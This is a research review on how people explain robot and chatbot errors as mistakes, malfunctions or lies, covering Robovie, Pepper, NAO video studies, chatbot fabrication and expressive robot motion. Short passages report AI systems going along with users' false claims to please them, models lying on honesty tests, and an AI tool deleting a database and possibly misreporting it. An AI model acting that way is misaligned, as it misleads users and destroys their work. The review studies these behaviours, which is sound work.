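Short and colleagues' players treated a false announcement as a malfunction, but in an experiment with a different robot, a false announcement led to accusations of lying. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had 40 undergraduates spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted with them and then ran a scavenger hunt. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), each student had two minutes to find items from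 a list and needed seven to win $20. All found at least seven, but Robovie told them they had found only five. Most argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

In 50-minute interviews, 65% of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average they held it less accountable than they would a human but more than a vending machine. The vending machine is a useful comparison because one that keeps someone's money causes a similar loss, and hardly anyone suspects it of having a motive.

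Robovie's false score may have drawn accusations when Nico's didn't because the students lost real money, had already had a friendly conversation with Robovie, and could argue with it about the count. The experiment didn't vary these factors separately, so it can't show which of them mattered.

A student could also hold Robovie accountable without thinking that it meant to do wrong, just as people blame a careless accountant for a wrong total without thinking that the accountant lied. The answers reported in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* suggest that many students didn't think Robovie malicious. Of the 40 students, 63% said that they could generally trust it, and 78% said that they would forgive it if it upset them. Descriptions of the experiment also differ on the cause of the event. Kahn and colleagues write that Robovie "incorrectly assessed" the students'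 performance, while Live Science calls it a lie.

A researcher in another room controlled Robovie, and hidden operators ran the robots that cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Participants who suspected that someone had intended the error were therefore right, but they had no way of knowing that the experimenters, not the robot, had intended it. The experiments show how people explain a robot that appears to act on its own. Someone whose home robot miscounts would have more reason to suspect a bug.

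### Expressive and motionless robots

A robot's manner might influence whether people treat its errors as social or mechanical. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested this with 50 men and Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and responded with sounds such as "uh-huh". With the other half, it stayed still.

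In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. In each session, they chatted and then did two tasks together. The man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, and Pepper suggested changes. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself.

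The researchers surveyed the men's trust in the robot and counted how often they changed a decision to match its advice. They also used a forehead sensor to measure activity at the front of the brain, and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva. The errors reduced the men's trust in Pepper and its influence on their decisions, whether or not it was expressive. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* gives an influence score of 0.25 before the errors and 0.10 after them.

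Accounts of the experiment differ on whether trust fell further for the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in that robot declined "faster and more dramatically". According to Drexel, self-reported trust dropped sharply for both robots, but only the drop for the expressive one carried over into the men's decisions. In their abstract, Topoglu and colleagues write that expressiveness "amplified" the effects of errors, but their examples are stronger brain activity and closer links between brain and hormone measures. They also conclude that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". The safest reading is that errors harmed trust in both robots, and that trust was more closely tied to behaviour, brain activity and oxytocin when the robot was expressive.

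In this study, higher levels of oxytocin, which is known as a bonding hormone, went with lower trust, most strongly when the expressive robot made errors. The researchers interpret this as vigilance towards a partner who is breaking the rules. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), written by four members of the team, argues that a motionless robot's error looks mechanical, while the same error by an expressive robot makes people judge the robot as they would judge a person.

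That would be an important finding about attribution, but the argument depends on how the brain activity is interpreted. Activity rose in two regions when the expressive robot made errors. One of them, the medial prefrontal cortex, helps people work out what others intend, but it may also be active for other reasons, so the activity alone doesn't show that the men were attributing intentions to Pepper. The analyses that linked brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behaviour were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers were looking for patterns rather than testing one they had specified in advance.

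The group had earlier found the opposite. *Using fNIRS to assess the effects of robot errors on social cognition*, by Topoglu, Joshi and colleagues, reports preliminary results from eight people who did the same kinds of tasks with Pepper. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when the robot behaved well, as the group had predicted, because they expected people to engage more with a robot that responds sensibly. Topoglu's doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), proposes that the effect depends on the setting, with good performance raising activity when people are working towards a shared goal and errors raising it when people are judging the robot socially. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the conflicting results make it hard to treat this activity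 as a marker of blame.

Another difficulty is that the errors always came after two good sessions in the main procedure, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the changes. Topoglu and colleagues checked their findings with data in which the order varied, and describe the support from these checks as small but in the same direction. All participants were young men, and all met the same model of robot.

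Both versions of Pepper also made social errors, since the motionless robot interrupted and reasoned badly too. To separate technical errors from social ones, an experiment would need mechanical faults as well, such as a dropped object or a frozen arm, from both an expressive and a motionless robot. It would also need to ask participants what they thought caused the errors. Topoglu and colleagues measured trust, rapport, decisions, brain activity and a hormone, but none of these measures records participants' own explanations of why Pepper interrupted them.

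## Video experiments on robots that lack ability or effort

In a live experiment, two robot errors usually differ in timing, in what the robot says and in how they affect the participant, as well as in their apparent cause. With video, researchers can film the same scene twice and change only the moment that suggests a cause. Everyone who watches a given version sees the same failure, and the researchers can question hundreds of viewers online straight afterwards.

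### A dropped toy and a thrown toy

Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, based their video experiment with robots on a theory of how people judge one another. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that observers think people can control their effort but not their ability. Observers feel sorry for a student who fails a test after studying hard and may offer help, but they get frustrated with one who went out partying instead and may refuse a second chance.

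To find out whether people treat robots the same way, the researchers filmed two versions of each of seven short scenes with NAO, the small humanoid robot from the live experiments. In one scene, NAO has to put a toy giraffe in a box. In the lack-of-ability version, the giraffe falls from its hands, but it still moves its arm to the box and opens its hands. In the lack-of-effort version, it grasps the giraffe properly, looks at the box and throws the toy away. In another scene, NAO has to draw a house. It either presses the marker so hard that it makes only a dot, or glances at the paper and throws the marker away.

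Sixty-three people from a university population watched the videos. 31 saw only the lack-of-ability versions, and 32 saw only the lack-of-effort versions. After each video, they rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5. The agency score was the average of five of these ratings, which measured how much the robot seemed to be in control and make its own decisions.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Lack of ability | Lack of effort |
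|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Pity | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| Wanting to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Willingness to help | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| Willingness to let it try again | 3.63 | 3.60 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The agency result fits the model's prediction that people who see a robot try and fail will mostly infer inability. But even the robot that threw things away scored below the scale's midpoint. Viewers flatly denied that the robot had human-like qualities in 44% of their answers about the lack-of-ability videos and 26% of their answers about the lack-of-effort ones.

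The experiment mostly did not find the feelings that Weiner's theory predicts. Viewers blamed the second robot more, but they were not significantly angrier with it or less willing to help it. A sample of 63 could have missed a moderate difference, though the two robots' averages on several of these measures were nearly identical. The researchers also tested ten questions about responsibility separately. After a standard correction for ten tests, the difference in disappointment would still be significant, but the difference in blame would not.

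Surprise may explain part of the effect. People tend to see minds in things that behave unpredictably, and viewers found the lack-of-effort robot less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for surprise, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank but remained significant. These results are hard to interpret because a throw may surprise people by looking deliberate, and adjusting for surprise would then also remove some of the effect under study.

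The thrown toy may also be too obvious a cue. A robot that hurls a marker across the table is making at least as much effort as one that presses too hard, but it is doing something else, which looks more like defiance than laziness. In another scene, the robot offers a high five, then pulls its arm away and laughs. A robot arm that stops short of a cup gives its owner no such hint. The experiment shows that people can respond to a strong sign of unwillingness, but it doesn't show whether they can detect a weak one.

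The researchers didn't separately check whether viewers saw the second set of videos as showing a lack of effort. They asked viewers to name the one major cause of each failure, but only to keep them attentive, and analyzed the ratings instead. Those written answers would have been the most direct evidence of what viewers thought caused the failures.

### Cheating makes a robot seem smarter

Video also lets researchers put a human in the robot's place. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, filmed a simplified game of Battleship, in which players hide ships on a grid and call out shots at each other's. One player, Kevin, was either a man or a NAO robot. He followed the rules in the honest video, but in the dishonest one he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The researchers analysed ratings from 179 people, who each watched both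 videos of either the man or the robot and scored him from 1 to 7.

Cheating lowered the human player's trustworthiness rating from 5.38 to 1.88 and the robot's from 5.63 to 2.36. The human's intelligence rating fell from 4.68 to 4.48, while the robot's rose from 4.95 to 5.22. These changes in intelligence ratings are small, but a difference this large between them would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

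Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with a typical member of its kind, so cheating at a board game seemed a poor strategy for a person but a surprisingly sophisticated one for a robot. If so, the robot's gain in apparent ability should fade as people get used to robots that cheat, which a single viewing can't test. The same act lowered the robot's honesty rating and raised its apparent ability, which illustrates why competence trust and integrity trust need separate measures.

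Viewers rated cheating as more intentional than honest play, but the increase was larger for the human (5.02 to 5.81) than for the robot (4.91 to 5.29). This difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also suspect that their single question about "intentionality" confused people. The ratings give some support to this, since an honest robot that simply takes its turn scored almost as high as an honest human.

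### Opinions that someone else dictated

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) tested how people take outside constraint into account when they judge a robot that acts on orders. In the study, 231 Americans watched a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana, given by either a graduate assistant or Pepper, the humanoid robot that also made social errors in the live experiments. The researchers told some viewers that the speaker had chosen the position and others that someone had assigned it. All viewers favoured legalisation, so the speech against it was the unpopular one.

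Viewers then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). An assigned speech is no evidence of the speaker's opinion, so the assigned side should not have affected the ratings. But viewers gave the human an average rating of 5.31 after a speech for legalisation and 4.00, the middle of the scale, after a speech against it, which was the unpopular side. The robot's ratings were 5.63 and 2.48, a gap more than twice as wide. Viewers therefore took a robot that had to argue against legalisation to be an opponent of it. They were also more confident in their judgments of the robot.

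Viewers took the assignment into account. They formed a better impression of the robot when it had to argue the unpopular side (4.71 out of 7) than when it had chosen to (3.91). The corresponding difference for the human was not significant. So viewers excused the robot for the speech but still attributed the opinion to it.

Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call this an error. A person can privately disagree with a speech they give, but viewers may assume that a programmed machine has no private opinion that could differ from its output. If so, viewers who say "the robot opposes legalisation" are only describing what the robot does. The researchers propose that people may be "social psychologists when interpreting other people and behaviorists when interpreting robots". The ratings can't show whether this is right, because the scale had no option for viewers who thought that the robot believed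 nothing at all.

The experiment involved no refusal, but it suggests that when a chatbot cites a rule, users may accept that its maker forbids the answer and still think the chatbot agrees with the ban.

### Betting on a robot arm

Violette and colleagues had viewers bet money because ratings alone carry no financial stakes. Their 326 participants started with $10 and bet $2 at a time, either on the robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the trash or on a coin toss. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The bet and the confidence rating were combined into a score from -5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

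Each person placed a bet, watched one video, and bet again. The video showed a failure (a slip, a lapse or one of three mistakes), one of these failures followed immediately by a success, or only a success. The table gives the average change in the score.

| What the arm did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | -3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze near the bottle | -2.46 | +1.60 |
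| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | -1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | -0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success with no earlier failure raised the score by 1.31. There was no reliable difference between this and the five videos in which the arm failed first and then succeeded.

The ranking of the failures is tentative. Differences that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 7% after correcting for the number of tests, which is above the 5% threshold the researchers set in advance.

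Some mistakes did little harm because viewers didn't see them as failures. Of those who watched the robot put the thermos in the trash, 42% said it had succeeded, although the plastic bottle was still on the table. Others noticed the failure but still thought the robot was skilled. One person who saw the stapler video believed in the robot's "abilities" but wasn't sure it would pick up the right item.

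Some people who saw the marker video blamed disobedience rather than a lack of capability. The arm had moved smoothly and completed a task nobody had requested, so inability was a less obvious explanation. The robot could just as well have misunderstood the request, and Violette and colleagues don't report how many people chose disobedience. But these responses show that a robot can look unwilling even when it doesn't throw anything.

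Confidence recovered quickly. All participants then saw two successful attempts, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video showed only a failure still scored lower on average (3.88) than everyone else (4.58).

A bet measures whether someone expects the robot to succeed, but not why they think it failed, because a robot that can't move the bottle and one that won't are equally bad bets. The attributions in this experiment come from the short written explanations, which the researchers sorted into themes.

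### What a viewer doesn't experience

Watching a robot fail on video is different from being harmed by its failure. The students who met the robot Robovie stood to lose $20 because of its false score, whereas nobody who watched NAO drop a giraffe needed the giraffe in the box. The betting study is a partial exception because its viewers had money on the outcome, but they didn't need the table cleared. They may also have bet on what the experimenters would count as a success. They couldn't step in either, whereas a real owner might stop a robot arm as soon as it reached for the stapler.

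It is unclear whether people hold a robot more or less responsible when they watch it on video than when they meet it. Van der Woerdt and Haselager suspect that people would hold a robot responsible more readily after dealing with it in person. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) found something closer to the opposite when they studied blame and punishment for a robot's wrongdoing. Some people in their two online video studies were willing to punish the robot, but participants in their laboratory study were unwilling to blame or punish it. Blame ratings from video studies may therefore not predict how people treat a robot in person.

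### The same error from a different body

Each of these experiments used only one robot design, so they can't show whether a robot's looks affect how people explain its failures. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, report that no study had directly compared a human-looking robot with a mechanical one making the same error. They expect the human-looking robot's error to seem more deliberate. Nobody appears to have run that comparison since, though several experiments come close.

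In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task*, people played a melody with the humanoid robot iCub, which either pressed a wrong key or got stuck moving back and forth between two keys. According to Esposito and colleagues, people treated the endless loop as a design glitch, while the wrong key did not reduce their tendency to explain the robot's behavior in terms of a mind.

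Malle and colleagues showed people drawings of agents facing moral dilemmas, changing the agent's body but not its act. According to van der Woerdt and Haselager, viewers blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for breaking a social norm, and blamed a mechanical robot much less. But a decision in a dilemma is plainly a choice, so viewers didn't have to work out whether the act was an accident.

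The closest test so far is *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026). Its 664 participants saw a picture of one of five robots or a man and read that the robot or man had offered them a free parking spot. The robots ranged from Jibo, which hardly resembles a person, to Geminoid, an android double of the man. For half the participants, the offer also came with $10, which is odd enough to need an explanation, but none was given.

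People explained the man's offer by his wishes or intentions far more often than any robot's offer, with no difference among the five robots. The extra $10 made such explanations more common for the robots. Suspicion of hidden motives or risks was equally low for the four robots that look like robots, higher for the android and highest for the man. Participants who imagined a person controlling the robot were about as suspicious of that person as of the robot.

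This evidence suggests that strange behaviour prompts people to look for a motive in a robot more than a human-like face does, at least until the face is almost human. But it comes from over-generous offers rather than failures, and from still pictures, which don't show how a robot moves. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) also found that people expect more human-like explanations from robots that look more human. It raises the possibility that people spontaneously attribute a mind even to a very machine-like robot but hesitate to say so when asked directly in a questionnaire.

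## Whether people call a confident AI error a lie

A chatbot has no arm or face, so a user can judge a false answer only by its words. Suppose someone asks for legal precedents and the chatbot names the parties and year of a court case that does not exist. The user might say that the chatbot lied, that it got something wrong or that it made the case up. These descriptions imply different causes. A liar could have told the truth but was unwilling to, whereas someone who gets something wrong was usually unable to, for example because they lacked information.

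### An invented court case

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition is making a statement you believe to be false to someone, intending them to believe it. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is elsewhere. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there.

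English speakers largely agree that the speaker's belief matters most in deciding whether a statement is a lie. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay that varied whether a human speaker's statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. Belief had the strongest effect on whether people called the statement a lie, and actual falsity had the weakest.

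An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes. Researchers who test AI systems for lying also distinguish such mistakes from lies. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, tells its AI judge to classify a sincerely believed falsehood as a factual error, and not to count evasion as a lie unless the assistant asserts something it believes is false.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses *bullshit* to mean speech without regard for truth. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, which Frankfurt calls "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the word fits language models better than "lying" or "hallucinating". They call it "soft" bullshit when the speaker is merely indifferent to truth, and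 "hard" bullshit when the speaker also tries to hide that indifference from the audience.

| Description | What would have to be true of the chatbot that cited the case |
|---|---|
| Lie | It represents the case as non-existent and cites it anyway, so that the user will believe in it |
| Honest mistake | It represents the case as real, perhaps because it has merged two real cases |
| Soft bullshit | Whether the case exists has no influence on the citation, which only has to look like one |

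The user sees the same citation in every row. A correct citation wouldn't settle the matter either. In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and his co-authors write that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

Asking again without pressure can help tell the causes apart. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a test of honesty in which a language model gets a neutral question about a claim three times and then two questions about related details. If all the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts it counts as a lie. If the answers conflict, the test doesn't count the model as lying. A user could do something similar by opening a new chat and asking whether the court case exists. A steady "no" would make a lie more likely, a steady "yes" would point to a mistake, and changing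 answers would suggest that the system has no settled view.

This test treats steady answers as something like belief, which is disputed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses the temptation to loosen the definition of lying to cover systems without beliefs or intentions. But researchers who search a model's internal workings for signs of deception are assuming that internal states matter, so the looser definition doesn't suit their work. The alternative is to look for states that play the role of beliefs and intentions in the model.

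"Bullshit" has a similar problem. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept is moral and applies to agents. People also agree little on what counts as bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, in which people judged whether AI-written text was bullshit. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

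### The robot at the reception desk

Kneer tested whether people apply the ordinary concept of lying to a machine. He recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed answers from the 333 native English speakers who passed his checks. Each read one version of a story about a hotel receptionist named Ken, who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" that could make its own decisions.

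In the story, a guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks that Mary is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, and he replies that she is not in the hotel. In half of the versions Mary is in her office, so the reply is false. In the other half she has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so the reply is true. Participants judged whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and how much blame he deserved.

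| Share who answered yes | Human, reply false | Robot, reply false | Human, reply true by chance | Robot, reply true by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

The percentages for intention are derived from the regression Kneer reports. When the reply was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was true by chance, they were significantly less likely to see an intention to deceive in the robot than in the human, but the difference in how often they called the reply a lie (75% versus 64%) was not significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robot about as much as the human in both cases.

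Participants blamed the robot and the human equally, even though some earlier studies had found that people judge the two by different standards. They could also easily have excused Ken, because his reply was close to a polite formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", which both understand as a polite way to say that she will not see him. On the traditional definition, this isn't a lie. Yet nearly everyone called Ken's reply a lie, whether he was a man or a robot.

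But the participants knew what Ken thought, because the story states his belief. It also gives him a motive and leaves little room for an innocent explanation. A real user of a chatbot is in the position of the guest, who hears that the manager is out and perhaps later sees her on the stairs. The guest might well conclude that Ken had made a mistake.

The design also omits the version closest to the invented court case. In all four versions, Ken asserts something he thinks is false. No participant read about a robot that sincerely believed Mary had left, or one that gave whatever reply sounded suitable. So the experiment shows that people will call a robot a liar when they know it has contradicted its own belief, but not whether they would also do so when it was merely wrong.

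Later work on robot deception often makes intention part of the definition too. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, studied how people judge three kinds of deception by robots. Their definition of the kind that includes lying covers cues that "intentionally misrepresent or omit details from the external world". A chatbot user would have to guess at that intention.

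### The words users choose

App reviews show how people describe false answers when no researcher has suggested a word. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected three million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They filtered these with keywords and a scoring program, read 1,000 of them and found 350 that clearly reported hallucinations. Among the most distinctive terms in those 350 reviews were "wrong" (150 occurrences), "incorrect" (120), "false" (95) and "made up" (70).

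Despite the study's title, "lie" is not among the listed terms and appears only as a keyword in one cluster of related words, with "invented" and "fabricated". The filter affected the counts because its keywords included "wrong info" and "made up", but they also included "bot is lying", so the filter doesn't explain why "lie" is missing. The published list is only a selection, so dozens of reviewers may still have accused an app of lying.

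"Wrong" describes the answer but not the cause of the error. "Made up" implies that the system produced the detail itself instead of copying someone else's error, but not that it knew the detail was false. The phrase would fit the invented court case whether the cause was a lie, a confused memory or indifference to truth.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university for examples of hallucinations, how they spot them and why they happen. Most of the 52 who tried to explain the cause pointed to the way the systems generate text. Many of these said that the systems predict likely words, and several said that the systems have to produce an answer whether or not they have one. One student's explanation was close to a definition of soft bullshit: "It tells me an answer just for the sake of giving me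 an answer."

Others described something more like an honest mistake. They blamed gaps or errors in the training data, and one thought ChatGPT hears the same error so often that it starts "to believe the wrong and share it". Shoufan and Esmaeil do not list lying among the causes. But they asked about "hallucination", a word that already suggests a malfunction, and students trained in computing may be less inclined than most people to suspect a motive. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a 2025 study by Rapp and colleagues in which novices often took nonsensical replies as signs of independent behaviour.

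The opposite wording produced a similar result. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had all said beforehand that they had received "deceptive" responses. The researchers used the word broadly, and users most often reported oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%). Only 16% reported fabricated stories. The researchers then interviewed 12 of the users in early 2024. Nine stressed that ChatGPT is not conscious and doesn't deceive on purpose. One, a robotics engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

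Six of the 12 interviewees offered an explanation for the false answers. Three thought ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds right even if it isn't, one thought it sometimes misreads words in the request, and one thought its data may be wrong. These explanations correspond to bullshit, misunderstanding and honest mistake. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they show that people who accept the label "deceptive" for an answer may reject "lie" when they have to explain what the system was doing.

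### Assured wording, corrections and false reports

A confident tone could lead people to call an AI's error either a lie or a mistake. People who sound confident usually believe what they are saying or want to seem to, so a confident falsehood from a person suggests either an honest mistake or a lie. A chatbot's confidence gives no such clue if it sounds equally sure of real and invented court cases.

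Several of the students mentioned how convincing false answers sound, and some had learned to distrust that style. One looked out for "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Another said the system adds extra information to make the user believe something false, which is close to accusing it of hard bullshit. But Shoufan and Esmaeil did not show students the same error in both confident and hesitant wording, so we can't tell from these remarks whether tone changes what people call the error.

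The students also reported that when a user challenged an answer, the chatbot sometimes returned to the same wrong answer and sometimes apologised or gave way even when the student was wrong. A person who repeats a false claim after seeing proof against it looks stubborn or dishonest, but Shoufan and Esmaeil class both of the chatbot's reactions as problems with hallucination. One student did see a motive when the chatbot gave way, writing that it "doesn't want to prove you wrong", but the motive was to please the user rather than mislead them.

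People are probably most likely to call a false report a lie when it is about the system's own actions. A chatbot may have no reliable information about a court case, but an AI agent that has just deleted a file often has a record of doing so. If it then reports that the file is intact, lack of information is a weaker explanation, much as malfunction was when the robot changed its hand at rock-paper-scissors. The user still can't be certain, because the software might have produced the report without using the record.

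Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You* discusses lying in connection with an AI tool from the software company Replit that deleted a database. It quotes James Hendler, a computer scientist, who says that AI "has no desires or intentions" of its own and that whether it lies depends on how one defines lying. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* readily uses the word for chatbots that went along with a user's false suggestions and invented film scenes. The word has some basis there even on a strict definition, because the university also reports that models can recognise a claim as false and still go along with it.

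The reviews and surveys don't compare false reports about the world with false reports about the system's own actions, or vary how the system responds when a user notices a false report. The closest evidence comes from the students who accused the robot Robovie of lying or cheating over its false score, but their experiment didn't test a different kind of error.

### Loose talk or a real accusation

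People say that their bathroom scales are lying without thinking that scales have beliefs, and "my chatbot lied to me" may be the same kind of remark. The interviews support this reading, since most interviewees denied any intent when the subject came up. Edwards and Edwards similarly suggest that people describe a robot's output in the language of belief without assuming that the robot has a mind.

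The best evidence that people aren't just speaking loosely when they say an AI lied comes from a related experiment. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer expected participants to deny that an AI system "really" knew what it was doing more often than they would for a person or a company. According to Kneer, participants could choose a weaker description, with "knowledge" in quotation marks, but most refused it. If they had been speaking loosely, they should have accepted it.

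That result comes from stories about harmful acts, and people may speak less literally about other kinds of acts. Kneer notes that people who accept an AI system's painting as art still won't agree that the system wanted to make a painting. Together, the studies suggest that people mean "lie" literally when a story states what the machine knows, and that many users of real chatbots, who don't know this, either avoid the word or don't mean it literally.

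Follow-up questions could check whether a particular user means "lie" literally. The most direct question is "Did the chatbot know the case didn't exist when it cited it?" Someone who answers no but still says it lied is using "lie" to mean "false statement". Researchers could also ask users to choose between "it lied", "it lied, in a manner of speaking", "it was wrong" and "it made something up without knowing or caring whether it was true". They could then add a fact that counts against a literal lie, such as that the chatbot also says the case exists when someone asks neutrally. A user who meant the accusation literally should withdraw it, but one who was speaking loosely has no reason to.

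People's behaviour is another test of whether they think a chatbot is lying. Some of the students checked an answer by asking the same chatbot for its source or how confident it was. That makes sense if they think it makes mistakes, but not if they think it is trying to deceive them, because a liar would lie about the source too. Asking the same question twice tells us less, since contradictory answers can expose either a guess or a lie. Someone who really suspects a lie should also start to doubt the chatbot's answers on subjects it handles well, and wonder who gains from the falsehood.

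Blame is harder to interpret. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 50% held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% the users. Blaming the designers seems to deny that the chatbot lied, but it could also mean that the designers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can lie to one another through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a cash machine. A user might likewise believe that the company is lying through its chatbot. That accusation would be hard to support for the invented court case, because the company may know that its system sometimes invents cases without knowing that it invented this one. It would be more plausible if the company had written the false answer into the chatbot's instructions.

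## Robots that show through movement what they cannot do

When a robot detects that it can't finish a task, the simplest response is to stop. But if an arm halts with its gripper on a cup, an onlooker can't tell what it was going to do with the cup or what stopped it. Someone who knew both could help, for example by emptying the cup. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a method for showing the goal and the obstacle through movement alone.

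### Earlier signals

Kobayashi and Yamada built a small sweeping robot that moved back and forth when it needed help with an obstacle (*Motion Overlap for a Mobile Robot to Express its Mind*, 2007). Most users helped it, and the movement worked significantly better than buzzers or blinking lights.

Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, arrived at a similar movement mathematically. The method searches for the behaviour that would lead a human observer to the right conclusion about the robot. In a simple grid world where the robot couldn't reach its goal, the best behaviour was to get as close as possible, back up and repeat.

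In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) showed 273 people animated clips of PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, doing tasks such as opening a door or delivering a drink. In some versions, the robot reacted to the outcome, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the robot's competence and intelligence at 4.72 when it reacted and 3.86 when it didn't. Whether it succeeded made about as much difference (4.74 for success and 3.86 for failure).

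A slump shows that the robot has detected the failure, but it doesn't show the cause. The animators also had the robot show forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle before reaching for it. This made viewers more sure of what the robot was trying to do, but their descriptions were not significantly more accurate. An animator also has to design such gestures separately for each task.

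### Computing an attempt

Kwon and colleagues wanted software that could produce a suitable movement for each task. Their method covers tasks in which the robot's hand gets stuck, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy or opening a locked cabinet. It has four steps:

1. The robot carries out the task normally until its hand can go no further. The hand's position and angle at this point are x_f, and the ones it should have reached are x_d.
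2. The software searches for an "attempt", a movement of the rest of the body that resembles the missing part of the task.
3. The robot performs the attempt and then rewinds to its pose at the failure point.
4. It repeats the attempt and the rewind twice more.

The search in the second step is a *trajectory optimisation*, which looks for the path with the lowest cost. A path ξ is a sequence of poses from ξ₀ to ξ_T, and each pose gives the settings of all the robot's joints. The software minimises

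c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

subject to two conditions: the hand stays at x_f throughout, and the robot doesn't collide with anything. The cost c is high when the path bears little resemblance to success. The sum penalises large jumps between one pose and the next, which keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness matters.

Kwon and colleagues tried three measures of resemblance. In the formulas, d is a distance between two changes, q_d is the pose the robot would have reached if the task had succeeded, and p_b(ξ) is the position of body point b, such as the elbow, in a given pose.

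- The *joint measure*, d(ξ_T − ξ₀, q_d − ξ₀), rewards the robot for changing its joint settings as it would have in a successful task.
- The *body-point measure*, Σ d(p_b(ξ_T) − p_b(ξ₀), p_b(q_d) − p_b(ξ₀)), rewards the elbow and shoulder for moving as they would have in a successful task.
- The *hand-imitation measure*, Σ d(p_b(ξ_T) − p_b(ξ₀), x_d − x_f), rewards the elbow, shoulder and base for moving as the hand would have. This formula uses only the positions in x_d and x_f, not the angles.

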